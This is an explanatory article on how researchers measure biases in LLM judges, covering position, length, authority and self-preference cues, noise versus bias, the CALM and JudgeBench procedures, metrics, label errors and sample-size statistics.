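# Measuring bias in LLM judges with verifiable answers and with preference data

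## What is an LLM judge, and when is its verdict biased?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores an answer or chooses the better of two. The answers mostly come from other language models. Before LLM judges, developers could grade open-ended text by hiring people, which was slow and expensive, or by using automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE. These metrics count the words a text shares with a reference text, so they miss most of what makes a story or an explanation good. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents the LLM judge as an attempt to combine the scale of automatic metrics with something like an expert's judgment.

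A judge's verdict can change for reasons unrelated to quality, such as one answer coming first, being longer, or including an invented citation. Researchers test for this by adding such a feature and checking whether the verdict changes. Some use questions with checkable answers, as in mathematics or coding, and others use pairs of answers for which someone has recorded a preference.

### What judges do and where developers use them

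An LLM judge is an ordinary language model plus a prompt. The standard prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a question, two answers, and instructions to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, then give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. This is called pairwise comparison. In single-answer grading, the judge rates one answer from 1 to 10. Either prompt can also include a reference solution.

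The choice between the formats depends partly on how many judgments each requires. Comparing every pair among *n* models takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgments per question, or 45 for ten models. Scoring each answer separately avoids this, but it may miss small differences between answers, and the scores tend to shift when the judge model changes.

LLM judges are most visible in leaderboards. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses automatic tests for many of the tasks in its index, but its benchmark of long business projects needs LLM judges. The judges check submissions against a rubric (a list of pass-or-fail criteria) and compare pairs of submissions on analysis and presentation. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm divides this work among panels of three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce bias towards a judge's own model family. Each verdict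 comes from a single judge on the panel, so the design spreads family preferences over many submissions, but any one verdict may still reflect such a preference.

Developers also use judges in training. Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward, and in mathematics and coding a program can often compute that reward by checking the answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how developers handle open-ended tasks: they split quality into rubric criteria, have an LLM judge assess each one and combine the results into a single number. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a setup in which the model being trained is also the judge on tasks that are hard to verify. Bias matters more in training than on a leaderboard because training can amplify it. For example, if the judge favours longer answers, the model learns to write longer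 ones.

LLM judges are also used to filter training data. For a German web corpus, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to score 500,000 pages for coherence, information value and educational quality. It then trained three small models to predict those scores and removed pages that fell below a threshold. Models trained this way can reproduce the judge's stylistic preferences as well as its sound judgments. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) examined a similar filter for English pages and found that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their "educational" scores in all 26 subject domains. On a sample of 100 pages, human raters with the same instructions gave scores that were on average 0.77 points lower than the LLM's.

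### Error, noise and bias

A simple arithmetic question helps to distinguish wrong, unstable and biased verdicts, which are easy to confuse. Zheng and colleagues use a question about a man who buys five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45. The correct total is $280. Suppose a judge has to choose between an answer of $280 and an answer of $295. The table gives the verdicts of three imaginary judges. Each judge sees the original pair four times, then four more times with a fake citation added to the $295 answer.

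| Judge's problem | Plain pair | Fake citation on the $295 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error | $295, $295, $295, $295 | $295, $295, $295, $295 |
| Noise | $280, $295, $280, $280 | $280, $280, $295, $280 |
| Bias | $280, $280, $280, $280 | $295, $295, $295, $295 |

**Error** is a wrong verdict, whatever its cause. The judge in the first row cannot do the sum, and the citation does not affect its verdict. In the real case, Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two wrong answers, $115 and $295. GPT-4 worked out the three subtotals correctly but added them up to $295 and judged that answer correct, although it reached the correct total of $280 when given the question alone. Over ten mathematics questions, each with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had produced beforehand. Zheng and colleagues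 classify this as limited grading ability, which seems fair, but it is hard to separate from bias because a wrong answer in the prompt pulled the judge's own arithmetic towards it.

**Noise** is variation in a judge's verdict between runs on the same input. Developers usually try to suppress it by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. This reduces noise but does not eliminate it. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on fixed model versions. On Arena-Hard, a leaderboard built on 500 user prompts, the rate of changed verdicts was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The highest rate in the study was 9.7%. The likely source is that cloud servers batch requests together, which alters the rounding of the calculations, but Ayyagari did not isolate the cause.

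Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found a higher figure under harsher conditions, testing two small OpenAI models at the default temperature of 1 on 29 pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality. Over 50 runs per pair, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that pair. Some of this variation may not be noise, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first would therefore look unstable even if it were perfectly repeatable.

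**Bias** is a systematic shift in a judge's verdicts caused by something that should not count. The shift is relative to the verdicts the same judge would give without that influence. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) explicitly defines the ideal verdict this way, so the ideal verdict need not be correct. A bias can therefore even improve accuracy. If the judge in the table's first row switched to $280 because someone had put the fake citation on that answer, its verdict would be correct but still biased.

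The distinction matters because averaging over repeated runs reduces noise but not bias. More runs of a biased judge only give a more precise estimate of its biased verdict. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro's flips mostly cancelled out, and the same models filled its top places in all ten runs, though two noisier Claude judges reshuffled their top three or five about half the time.

A judge can also repeat its verdicts consistently and still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and presented every pair of answers in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would give each position half of the wins. The share differed from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, but the last two repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly.

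### How the first biases got their names

The common vocabulary comes largely from Zheng and colleagues. Their June 2023 paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, proposed using strong language models in place of human graders, and described three biases of such judges. Peiyi Wang and colleagues had reported the first, position bias, a month earlier in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. They found that, with ChatGPT as the judge, a weaker model could beat ChatGPT itself when the weaker model's answers were placed second.

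To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed each pair of very similar answers to a judge in both orders, with instructions to ignore the order. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. They conceded that the test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. But noise probably doesn't explain most of the inconsistency, because GPT-4 favoured the first answer in 30% of cases and the second in 5%, and noise alone would have split the two about evenly.

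To test for verbosity bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items, and put the reworded list before the original. This made the answers longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the longer answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. Current judges seem much less biased by length. Across 21 models, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and the difference in length, never much above 0.01. But they used ordinary answers of varying length, so their result does not show how the same judges would handle a padded list.

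The term "self-enhancement bias" comes from social psychology, where it refers to people's flattering views of themselves. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human graders did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues did not settle whether the models have this bias, because they saw no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

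### The main cues, and what "injected" means

Later work lengthened the list. A cue, in what follows, is a feature that should not change the verdict and that a researcher adds to an answer or to the judge's prompt. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, define twelve biases, most of which have a cue of their own, and the survey by Gu and colleagues covers much the same ground. Eight cues matter most here:

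- Position is the place of an answer in the prompt, first or second.
- Length means extra words that bring no extra information.
- Majority opinion is a statement that, for example, 90% of people believe one answer to be better.
- Authority lends an answer the weight of an expert or a source, such as a book that does not exist.
- Emotional tone wraps the same content in cheerfulness, regret or anger.
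- Distraction is an irrelevant remark, for instance that one of the assistants loves pasta.
- Formatting makes an answer more attractive to look at, with emojis or bullet points.
- Own authorship means that the judge itself wrote one of the answers.

This list may not be complete. *BiasScope* (2026) objects that researchers found many of these biases by hand, one at a time, and that such a search cannot cover everything that might sway a judge.

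"Bias injection" is the usual name for adding a cue, and it invites a misunderstanding. Ye and colleagues write the judge's input as an instruction *I*, a question *Q* and two answers *R*₁ and *R*₂, so that the verdict is

*y* = LLM(*I*, *Q*, *R*₁, *R*₂).

A modification *g* then changes one of the answers or the instruction, and the same judge gives a new verdict:

*ŷ* = LLM(*I*, *Q*, *R*₁, *g*(*R*₂)) or *ŷ* = LLM(*g*(*I*), *Q*, *R*₁, *R*₂).

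A fake citation goes into the answer, and a claim about majority opinion goes into the instruction. These cues only bring out a tendency that the judge already had, because injecting them does not change its weights, the numbers set by training.

Two of the eight cues, position and own authorship, fit this scheme awkwardly. Some answer always has to come first, so researchers swap the answers' positions instead of adding a cue. Own authorship is a fact about where a text came from, so researchers can't simply add it to an answer.

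### Which verdict was right?

Ye and colleagues treat a difference between *y* and *ŷ* as a sign of bias. Noise aside, this is valid only if the modification did not change the answer's merit. The citation in the bookstore example did not change it, since $295 is wrong with or without a citation, so a judge that switches to $295 has made a mistake because of the citation.

Another MT-Bench question asks for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii. Suppose someone lengthens the weaker of two posts and the judge's verdict switches to it. The added text may be padding that misled the judge, or it may have made the post better than its rival, in which case the new verdict is correct. The verdict changes in the same way in both cases, so we can't call the change a bias without knowing which post is better. Position is a partial exception, because if the verdict reverses when the same two posts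 trade places, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. But we still need to know which post is better to tell which order misled the judge.

That knowledge can come from a verifiable answer, meaning one whose correctness anybody can check against a known result or by running tests. It can also come from a preference label, which records that a person, a model or the procedure behind a dataset ranked one answer above the other. Checking the bookstore total shows whether $280 is correct, but not whether one correct explanation is clearer than another. A preference label can reflect clarity, but it depends on someone's taste, and tastes differ. In Zheng and colleagues' study, human experts agreed with one another on only about four in five of the pairs where neither expert voted for a tie. The person behind the label may also have liked the longer Hawaii post merely because it was longer.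 A judge with the same weakness would then match the label, and the test would count its biased verdict as correct.

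## How is a bias injected, and which numbers record its effect?

Ye and colleagues named their test procedure CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases). Later tests mostly keep its basic design but change details such as which answer receives the cue and how changed verdicts are counted. These details matter because the same set of verdicts can yield very different figures for the size of a bias.

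### The CALM procedure

CALM starts with a question and two answers, one better than the other. It adapts the judge's prompt from Zheng and colleagues but removes the option of a tie. The prompt tells the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. For those cues, CALM therefore measures whatever bias remains despite the instruction.

Next, a second language model, usually GPT-4-Turbo, rewrites one answer to add the cue. One example in the paper asks for the dot product of the vectors (−3, 5) and (−2, 1), and both answers correctly give 11. To test for length bias, the rewriting model expands one answer while following instructions to stay within the scope of the original. To test for authority bias, it writes a citation to a made-up book about arithmetic, using a template with a random surname, year and page number, and the citation is added to the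 answer. Cues in the instruction, such as majority opinion, only require a fixed sentence.

The judge then gives three verdicts on each pair: *y* on the original, *y*′ on the original again, and *ŷ* on the version with the cue. Ye and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 0.7, so *y* and *y*′ can differ, but only through noise. A difference between *y* and *ŷ* may also come from the cue.

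A rewrite must not change whether an answer is correct, and it should preserve the meaning as far as possible. Researchers check this by hand or with another model, but some unwanted changes remain. In the dot-product example, the longer answer also became chatty ("ya know?"), so a judge that stopped preferring it may have been responding to the tone rather than the length.

One CALM test breaks the rule on purpose. To see whether judges overlook fallacies, the rewriting model makes the better answer's reasoning chaotic. A good judge should then switch to the other answer, and Ye and colleagues say they count a switch as correct. Yet the metric they list for this test is the robustness rate, which is higher when judges don't switch. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* that overlooking a fallacy is an error, not a bias. This seems right, since bad reasoning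 should count against an answer.

### Which answer gets the cue?

CALM's length test lengthens only the worse answer. *BiasScope* likewise adds all its cues to the worse answer, so if a cue makes the judge switch to that answer, the cue has misled the judge.

Adding a cue to just the worse answer reveals a bias only if the cue makes the judge more likely to favor that answer. Ye and colleagues added emotional tones to the better answer and, separately, to the worse one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its original verdict in only 25.6% of pairs when the better answer sounded angry, but in 97.3% when the worse answer did. The judge apparently penalized anger, so a test that placed the cue only on worse answers would have found almost no bias. If researchers don't know in advance whether a cue helps or hurts an answer, they need to try it on both.

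Two-way rewriting changes both answers. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash add a feature to the worse answer and weaken or remove it in the better one. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did the same with questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. In its test of confident wording, the wrong answer might begin "It is definitively established that" and the right one "It is possible that".

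The larger contrast makes the test more sensitive, but it doesn't show which half of the rewriting changed the judge's choice. Weakening the right answer can also make it worse in ways that a judge should take into account. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, tested length bias by cutting correct solutions to mathematics problems down to the final number. This shortened the correct answers from an average of 103 tokens (word fragments) to 2, while the wrong answers still averaged 139. The bare number is still correct, so the rewrite follows CALM's rule. But a worked solution is more useful than a bare number, and some judges may have changed their choice for that reason.

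### Measures with and without a label

Suppose a test has *N* pairs, and *L* is the answer in each pair that the label marks as better. The main measures are:

- Robustness rate = (number of pairs with *ŷ* = *y*) / *N*
- Consistency rate = (number of pairs with *y*′ = *y*) / *N*
- Accuracy before injection = (number of pairs with *y* = *L*) / *N*
- Accuracy after injection = (number of pairs with *ŷ* = *L*) / *N*
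- Error rate = 1 − accuracy, before or after injection

The robustness and consistency rates only compare the judge's verdicts with one another, so they need no labels, while accuracy and error rate do. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which tested judges on text with a corrupted surface but unchanged meaning, states that the share of changed verdicts, which needs no labels, measures stability, not correctness.

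Zhou and colleagues object to CALM on these grounds. A judge that picks the wrong answer both times counts as robust, and one that moves from the wrong answer to the right one counts as biased. Their own measure, the bias sensitivity rate, looks only at pairs that the judge first got right and gives the share that it then gets wrong:

Bias sensitivity rate = (number of pairs with *y* = *L* and *ŷ* ≠ *L*) / (number of pairs with *y* = *L*).

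Some papers use the same words for different quantities. Yang and colleagues define "consistency" as the share of pairs that the judge gets right both before and after injection, so a judge that never changes its verdicts can still score low. Ye and colleagues calculate an "error rate" for self-preference by dividing the score a model gives its own answer by the score other models give that answer, then subtracting one, so the rate doesn't measure errors in the usual sense.

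### A worked example

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs and is right on 70. After a bias is injected, 12 verdicts go from right to wrong and 5 go from wrong to right.

| | Right after injection | Wrong after injection |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 58 | 12 |
| **Wrong before** | 5 | 25 |

When the judge sees the original pairs a second time, it repeats 95 of its 100 verdicts. The measures come out as follows.

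| Measure | Calculation | Result | Needs a label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness rate | (58 + 25) / 100 | 83% | No |
| Consistency rate | 95 / 100 | 95% | No |
| Accuracy before | (58 + 12) / 100 | 70% | Yes |
| Accuracy after | (58 + 5) / 100 | 63% | Yes |
| Error rate after | (12 + 25) / 100 | 37% | Yes |
| Bias sensitivity rate | 12 / 70 | 17% | Yes |
| Right both times | 58 / 100 | 58% | Yes |

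The same cue changed 17% of the verdicts, made 17% of the correct ones wrong, and lowered accuracy by 7 points. The first two figures are equal by coincidence.

Based on the consistency rate, we would expect noise alone to cause about 5 of the 17 changes, which leaves 12. Ye and colleagues report this difference between the two rates as the Bias Impact Score, which here is 95% − 83% = 12 points. The subtraction is rough, because noise can also undo a change that the cue would have caused. The baseline is also uncertain, since 5 changes in 100 could plausibly come from a judge whose true rate of noisy changes is anywhere from 2% to 11%.

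More reruns would give a better baseline, but the 50-run figure from Yagubyan can't be compared directly with CALM's consistency rate. The 50-run figure counts departures from the judge's most common verdict, which are rarer than disagreements between two runs. If a judge gives its less common verdict 10% of the time, two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, so its consistency rate in CALM would be 82%.

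A rerun also can't show whether an arbitrary edit would have changed the verdict. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), a study of how names and similar details affect language models' decisions, tested this with 20 control versions of each case. Each control replaced words in the same part of the text with random words of equal length. A cue counted as having a targeted effect only if it changed more decisions than the random edits did.

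Noise changes some of the judge's answers between runs, which lowers the robustness rate and raises the bias sensitivity rate. On average, it doesn't affect the change in accuracy. Two runs on the same material are interchangeable, so noise should cause as many changes from right to wrong as from wrong to right, even if the judge is mostly right.

In Zhou and colleagues' data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a bias sensitivity rate of 10.2% over 4,504 pairs, with 384 verdicts going from right to wrong. But 291 went from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only 2.1 points. Those 291 made up 40% of the verdicts that were wrong at first, and a cue that favours the wrong answer can't easily explain them. They probably reflect close calls, noise or side effects of the rewriting, and many of the 384 may have the same causes. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts went from right to wrong and only 118 from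 wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 21.5 points.

Accuracy after injection is hard to interpret without accuracy before it, which Yin and colleagues don't report for most of their cues. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer in 78.8% of pairs with fake citations, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many of the mistakes the citations caused. The judge reached 99% in the test of confident wording, which used the same benchmark. It could evidently recognise most of the right answers, so the citations probably caused most of its mistakes in the citation test.

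### What wrong labels do

Labels can be wrong too. Let *a* be the judge's true accuracy and *e* the share of wrong labels, and suppose the wrong labels fall at random, regardless of the judge's verdicts. A verdict can then match the label in two ways. Either the judge and the label are both right, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *e*), or both are wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)*e*. Measured accuracy is the sum:

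*m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*.

If injection lowers true accuracy from *a*₀ to *a*₁, the constant *e* cancels out of the difference:

*m*₀ − *m*₁ = (1 − 2*e*)(*a*₀ − *a*₁).

Random label errors therefore shrink the measured fall by the factor 1 − 2*e*. In the worked example, if the true accuracies are 70% and 63% and 10% of the labels are wrong, measured accuracy falls from 66% to 60.4%, which is 5.6 points instead of 7. The measured fall is 4.2 points if 20% of the labels are wrong, and zero if half are wrong.

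The same algebra describes a judge that makes mistakes when it marks answers as correct or incorrect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a formula with separate rates for accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. If both rates equal *e*, it reduces to the formula for *m* above. They correct the raw score by running the formula backwards, a method that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978. For labels, this gives

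*a* = (*m* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*),

which turns the measured 66% back into 70%. Somebody first has to estimate *e* by checking a sample carefully, and the uncertainty of that estimate carries over. In one of Lee and colleagues' illustrations, a confidence interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 checked examples, even with unlimited test data.

The shrinkage formula fails if researchers always place the cue on the answer labelled worse. When the label is wrong, the cue lands on the better answer. A judge that follows the cue then chooses correctly, but the test counts its choice as a new mistake.

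Let *d* be the fall in true accuracy on correctly labelled pairs, where the cue sits on the worse answer, and *u* the rise on mislabelled pairs, where it sits on the better one. The measured fall is

(1 − *e*)*d* + *eu*, and not (1 − 2*e*)*d*.

If *e* = 10%, *d* = 7 points and *u* = 3 points, the measured fall is 6.3 + 0.3 = 6.6 points, whereas the shrinkage formula would give 5.6. True accuracy over all the pairs fell by 6.3 − 0.3 = 6.0 points, so the wrong labels make the cue look slightly more harmful than it was. When the label decides where the cue goes, a change from "right" to "wrong" means that the verdict moved to the answer with the cue, whichever answer was better. The test therefore still measures how strongly the cue shifts verdicts, but it only approximates the loss of accuracy.

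Correcting both accuracies with the same *e* won't fix this. In the example, the labels mark as correct 90% of the judge's truly correct verdicts before injection but 88.6% afterwards, and they mark as wrong 90% of its truly wrong verdicts before but 92.5% afterwards. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies the same kind of problem in comparisons of two models when the judge's error rate differs between their answers. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using the same correction for both models made the better one look worse, with seemingly high confidence.

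Researchers can avoid the problem of wrong labels by counting how many verdicts move towards the cue and how many move away from it. They can do this without labels because they know where they put the cue. Unlike the robustness rate, this count also records the direction of each change.

### How many pairs are enough?

Even with perfect labels, a test samples only some of the pairs it could have used. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual standard error of an accuracy *a* measured on *n* independent items:

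SE = √(*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*).

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For a judge with 70% accuracy, the figures are:

| Pairs | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 7.1 points | ±13.9 points |
| 350 | 2.4 points | ±4.8 points |
| 620 | 1.8 points | ±3.6 points |

With 42 pairs, the interval runs from about 56% to 84%, which is too wide to distinguish a mediocre judge from a good one. The formula may also be unreliable at that size because it relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred items and finds that bootstrap intervals, which resample the data, also perform poorly. Zhou and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works better with small samples. For 29 correct verdicts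 out of 42, it runs from 54% to 81%.

The usual standard error formula understates the error when the same question is used more than once, because the items are no longer independent. For example, 350 pairs judged in both orders are not 700 independent pairs. Miller found that allowing for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. Treating each question and all its variants as one unit corrects the problem.

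Bias tests have an advantage here, because the judge sees the same pairs before and after injection. If the two accuracies in the worked example came from separate sets of 100 pairs, the standard error of their difference would be

√((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.63 × 0.37) / 100) = 6.7 points.

But 83 of the 100 verdicts did not change, so differences between easy and hard pairs mostly cancel out. A paired calculation uses only the changes. With *b* = 12 changes from right to wrong and *c* = 5 from wrong to right,

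SE = √((*b* + *c*) / *n* − ((*b* − *c*) / *n*)²) / √*n* = 4.1 points.

Getting the same precision from separate sets would take more than twice as many pairs in each.

McNemar's test starts from the assumption that the cue has no systematic effect, so each change is equally likely to go either way. Under that assumption, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 happens about 14% of the time, so the worked example does not establish that the cue lowered accuracy. With 400 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 48 to 20 and the probability about 0.1%.

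*Judging the Judges* (2026), which compared ways of reducing bias on 400 pairs, estimates that McNemar's test needs roughly 40 to 50 changes in correctness to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect. If 17% of verdicts change, as in the example, that requires about 240 to 290 pairs. The number of changes needed depends on how unevenly they split between right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right.

McNemar's test can miss a cue that attracts the judge in some pairs and repels it in others. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of bias in medical AI agents, simulated such a case and found that the test had almost no power to detect it, although the paper accepted the test as valid with a single run per condition. The robustness rate would reflect the changes but not their direction, so it makes sense to report both the test and the rate, along with *b* and *c*.

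*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers include any statistics. Arawjo recommends confidence intervals on paired differences and refuses to calculate statistics for fewer than 15 items. Reported uncertainty can also be wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing in which typical standard errors were 40 to 60% too small.

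Testing many cues also raises the chance of false positives. Twelve cues and six judges give 72 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would look significant even if no cue had any effect. *When Names Change Verdicts* adjusts for this across its 330 tests. *BiasScope* uses a much weaker test, accepting a candidate bias whenever the error rate rises at all after injection. A cue with no real effect could pass almost half the time.

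## How do verifiable answers become a test for judges?

An answer key shows whether a solution is right. A test for judges needs two solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and the wrong one must not be too easy to spot. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to make such pairs from any dataset that includes a way to check answers. Researchers use the JudgeBench pairs to rank judges and to build bias tests such as JudgeBench-Pro.

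### From an answer key to a pair

The questions come from three existing benchmarks. MMLU-Pro supplies the knowledge questions, drawn from its 12,032 college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options each. LiveBench supplies logic puzzles and competition mathematics, and adds new questions every month so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. LiveCodeBench supplies problems from programming contests.

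Tan and colleagues had one strong model, GPT-4o, answer each question several times. They checked every answer and threw out the questions GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong. Each remaining question had at least one right answer and one wrong answer that could be paired.

This step removes most of the questions. For the knowledge set, they drew 100 questions from each of 14 subjects and collected five answers to each question, for 7,000 answers in all. Only 347 of the 1,400 questions had both right and wrong answers. From these they picked 11 pairs per subject at random, for a total of 154 pairs.

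The surviving questions are mostly ones on which the model is unreliable. If GPT-4o answers a question correctly with probability *p* each time, five independent attempts include both a right and a wrong answer with probability

1 − *p*⁵ − (1 − *p*)⁵.

That is 94% for *p* = 0.5, 41% for *p* = 0.9 and 5% for *p* = 0.99. The filter is based on the idea that a model which can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so the pairs should be hard to judge.

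One pair concerns the capacity of a noisy communication channel. The signal and noise together are limited to a total power of 2, and the noise has a power of 1. That leaves 1 for the signal, so the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits. GPT-4o's wrong answer uses the same formula but gives the signal the full power of 2, which yields ½ log₂(1 + 2) ≈ 0.79 bits. Both answers look competent, and the judge has to notice that the power limit covers the noise as well as the signal.

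Automatic checking can miss a correct answer because of a typo. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4o to end each multiple-choice answer by writing its chosen letter five times, and a program searched for that string. In one case GPT-4o chose the right option, I, but wrote "IIIIi", and the program found no valid answer. If that answer had been paired with another correct one and labeled wrong, a judge could have matched the label only by penalizing the typo. To catch such errors, Tan and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini compare the answers with the key, and they dropped any answer on which the two checks disagreed. The checks agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's answers to the knowledge questions. The coding problems did not go through this second check.

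The procedure produced 350 pairs. Tan and colleagues then repeated it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the generating model, which gave a second set of 270 pairs.

| Category | Source | GPT-4o pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 154 | 154 |
| Reasoning | LiveBench | 98 | 51 |
| Mathematics | LiveBench | 56 | 34 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench | 42 | 31 |
| **Total** | | **350** | **270** |

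### Why one model writes both answers

Tan and colleagues give three reasons not to take the right answer from one model and the wrong answer from another, though this would be simpler. A weaker model's mistakes may be obvious. Two models also write differently, so a judge could respond to style instead of checking the content. And if the judge wrote one of the answers, self-preference could affect its verdict.

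Using one model also keeps the answers similar in length on average. In the GPT-4o set, right answers average 562 tokens and wrong ones 561, which Tan and colleagues take as evidence that they have dealt with length bias. But the two answers in a pair often differ in length. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 169 of the 350 pairs have answers within about 15% of each other in length. In the other pairs, the right answer is longer half the time, so a judge gains no advantage by favoring long answers, but this bias can still cause mistakes.

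Generating each set of pairs with one model makes them especially hard for that model to judge, so its own score isn't directly comparable with the others. The two sets also differ in difficulty for outside judges. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) ran four "decision models", which output probabilities instead of text, on both sets and found accuracies of 81–85% on the GPT-4o pairs and 74–78% on the Claude pairs.

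### Is the right answer always the better one?

The answer key shows which answer is right, but a test for judges also needs a reason to call that answer better. Tan and colleagues say a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then whether people would like its style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "1+1=2" is true but ignores the question, so it should lose to "Barcelona", which is wrong but tries to answer it. When both answers address the question, the correct one should win, however clear the wrong one is.

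This ordering is a value choice that an answer key can't justify. A student might learn more from a clear solution with a slip in the last line than from a correct one they can't follow. The order of the first two criteria is also debatable. Under a strict reading, the "IIIIi" answer broke a formatting instruction and should lose to a wrong answer that obeyed it. Few people would want that result, and Tan and colleagues avoided it by dropping such answers. Subramanian reversed the order, telling judges to put correctness first and instructions second.

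The prompts that Tan and colleagues used don't state their ordering either. The simplest one asks which output is better. Their main comparison of models uses the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer, correct any mistakes in the two answers, and then consider helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and, when needed, creativity. A judge that picks a clear but wrong answer fails the test, though it hasn't plainly disobeyed its prompt.

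I would not expect the ordering to change many labels in practice.

The two answers share an author and a style, and both are usually attempts to answer the question. People who ask a question with one right answer mostly want that answer.

### The scoring rule and its chance level

The judge sees each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Tan and colleagues count the pair as correct if the judge picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. Opposite verdicts and two ties both count as wrong. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls the version without ties "consistent accuracy" and describes judging in both orders as standard practice.

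Requiring a judge to pick the correct answer in both orders of a pair lowers the score it can get by guessing. A judge that guesses independently each time and never declares a tie is right twice with probability ½ × ½ = 25%, although the charts in the JudgeBench paper show random guessing at 50%. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0, because it is right once and wrong once on every pair.

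The chance level depends on how often a judge reverses its verdict when the two answers swap positions. Suppose its verdicts are unrelated to correctness, it never calls a tie, and it reverses its verdict on a share *f* of the pairs. The reversed pairs all count as wrong, and it gets half of the others right by chance, so its expected score is (1 − *f*)/2.

| Judge that can't tell which answer is right | Pairs reversed | JudgeBench score | Accuracy averaged over both orders |
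|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer* | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 100% | 0% | 50% |

*Assuming the right answer is the longer one in half of the pairs.

Ties complicate this further. If a guessing judge calls a tie with probability *t* and otherwise picks at random, its expected score is

((1 − *t*)/2)² + 2*t*(1 − *t*)/2 = (1 − *t*)(1 + 3*t*)/4.

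This starts at 25% without ties, peaks at 33% when a third of the verdicts are ties, and falls to 0% when all of them are.

Position bias can greatly lower a judge's score. With the simplest prompt, Mistral 7B, a small model, picked the first answer in 624 of 700 judgments and scored 7.4%. With the Arena-Hard prompt, it called a tie in 618 of 700 and scored 6.6%. Neither score means that it preferred wrong answers.

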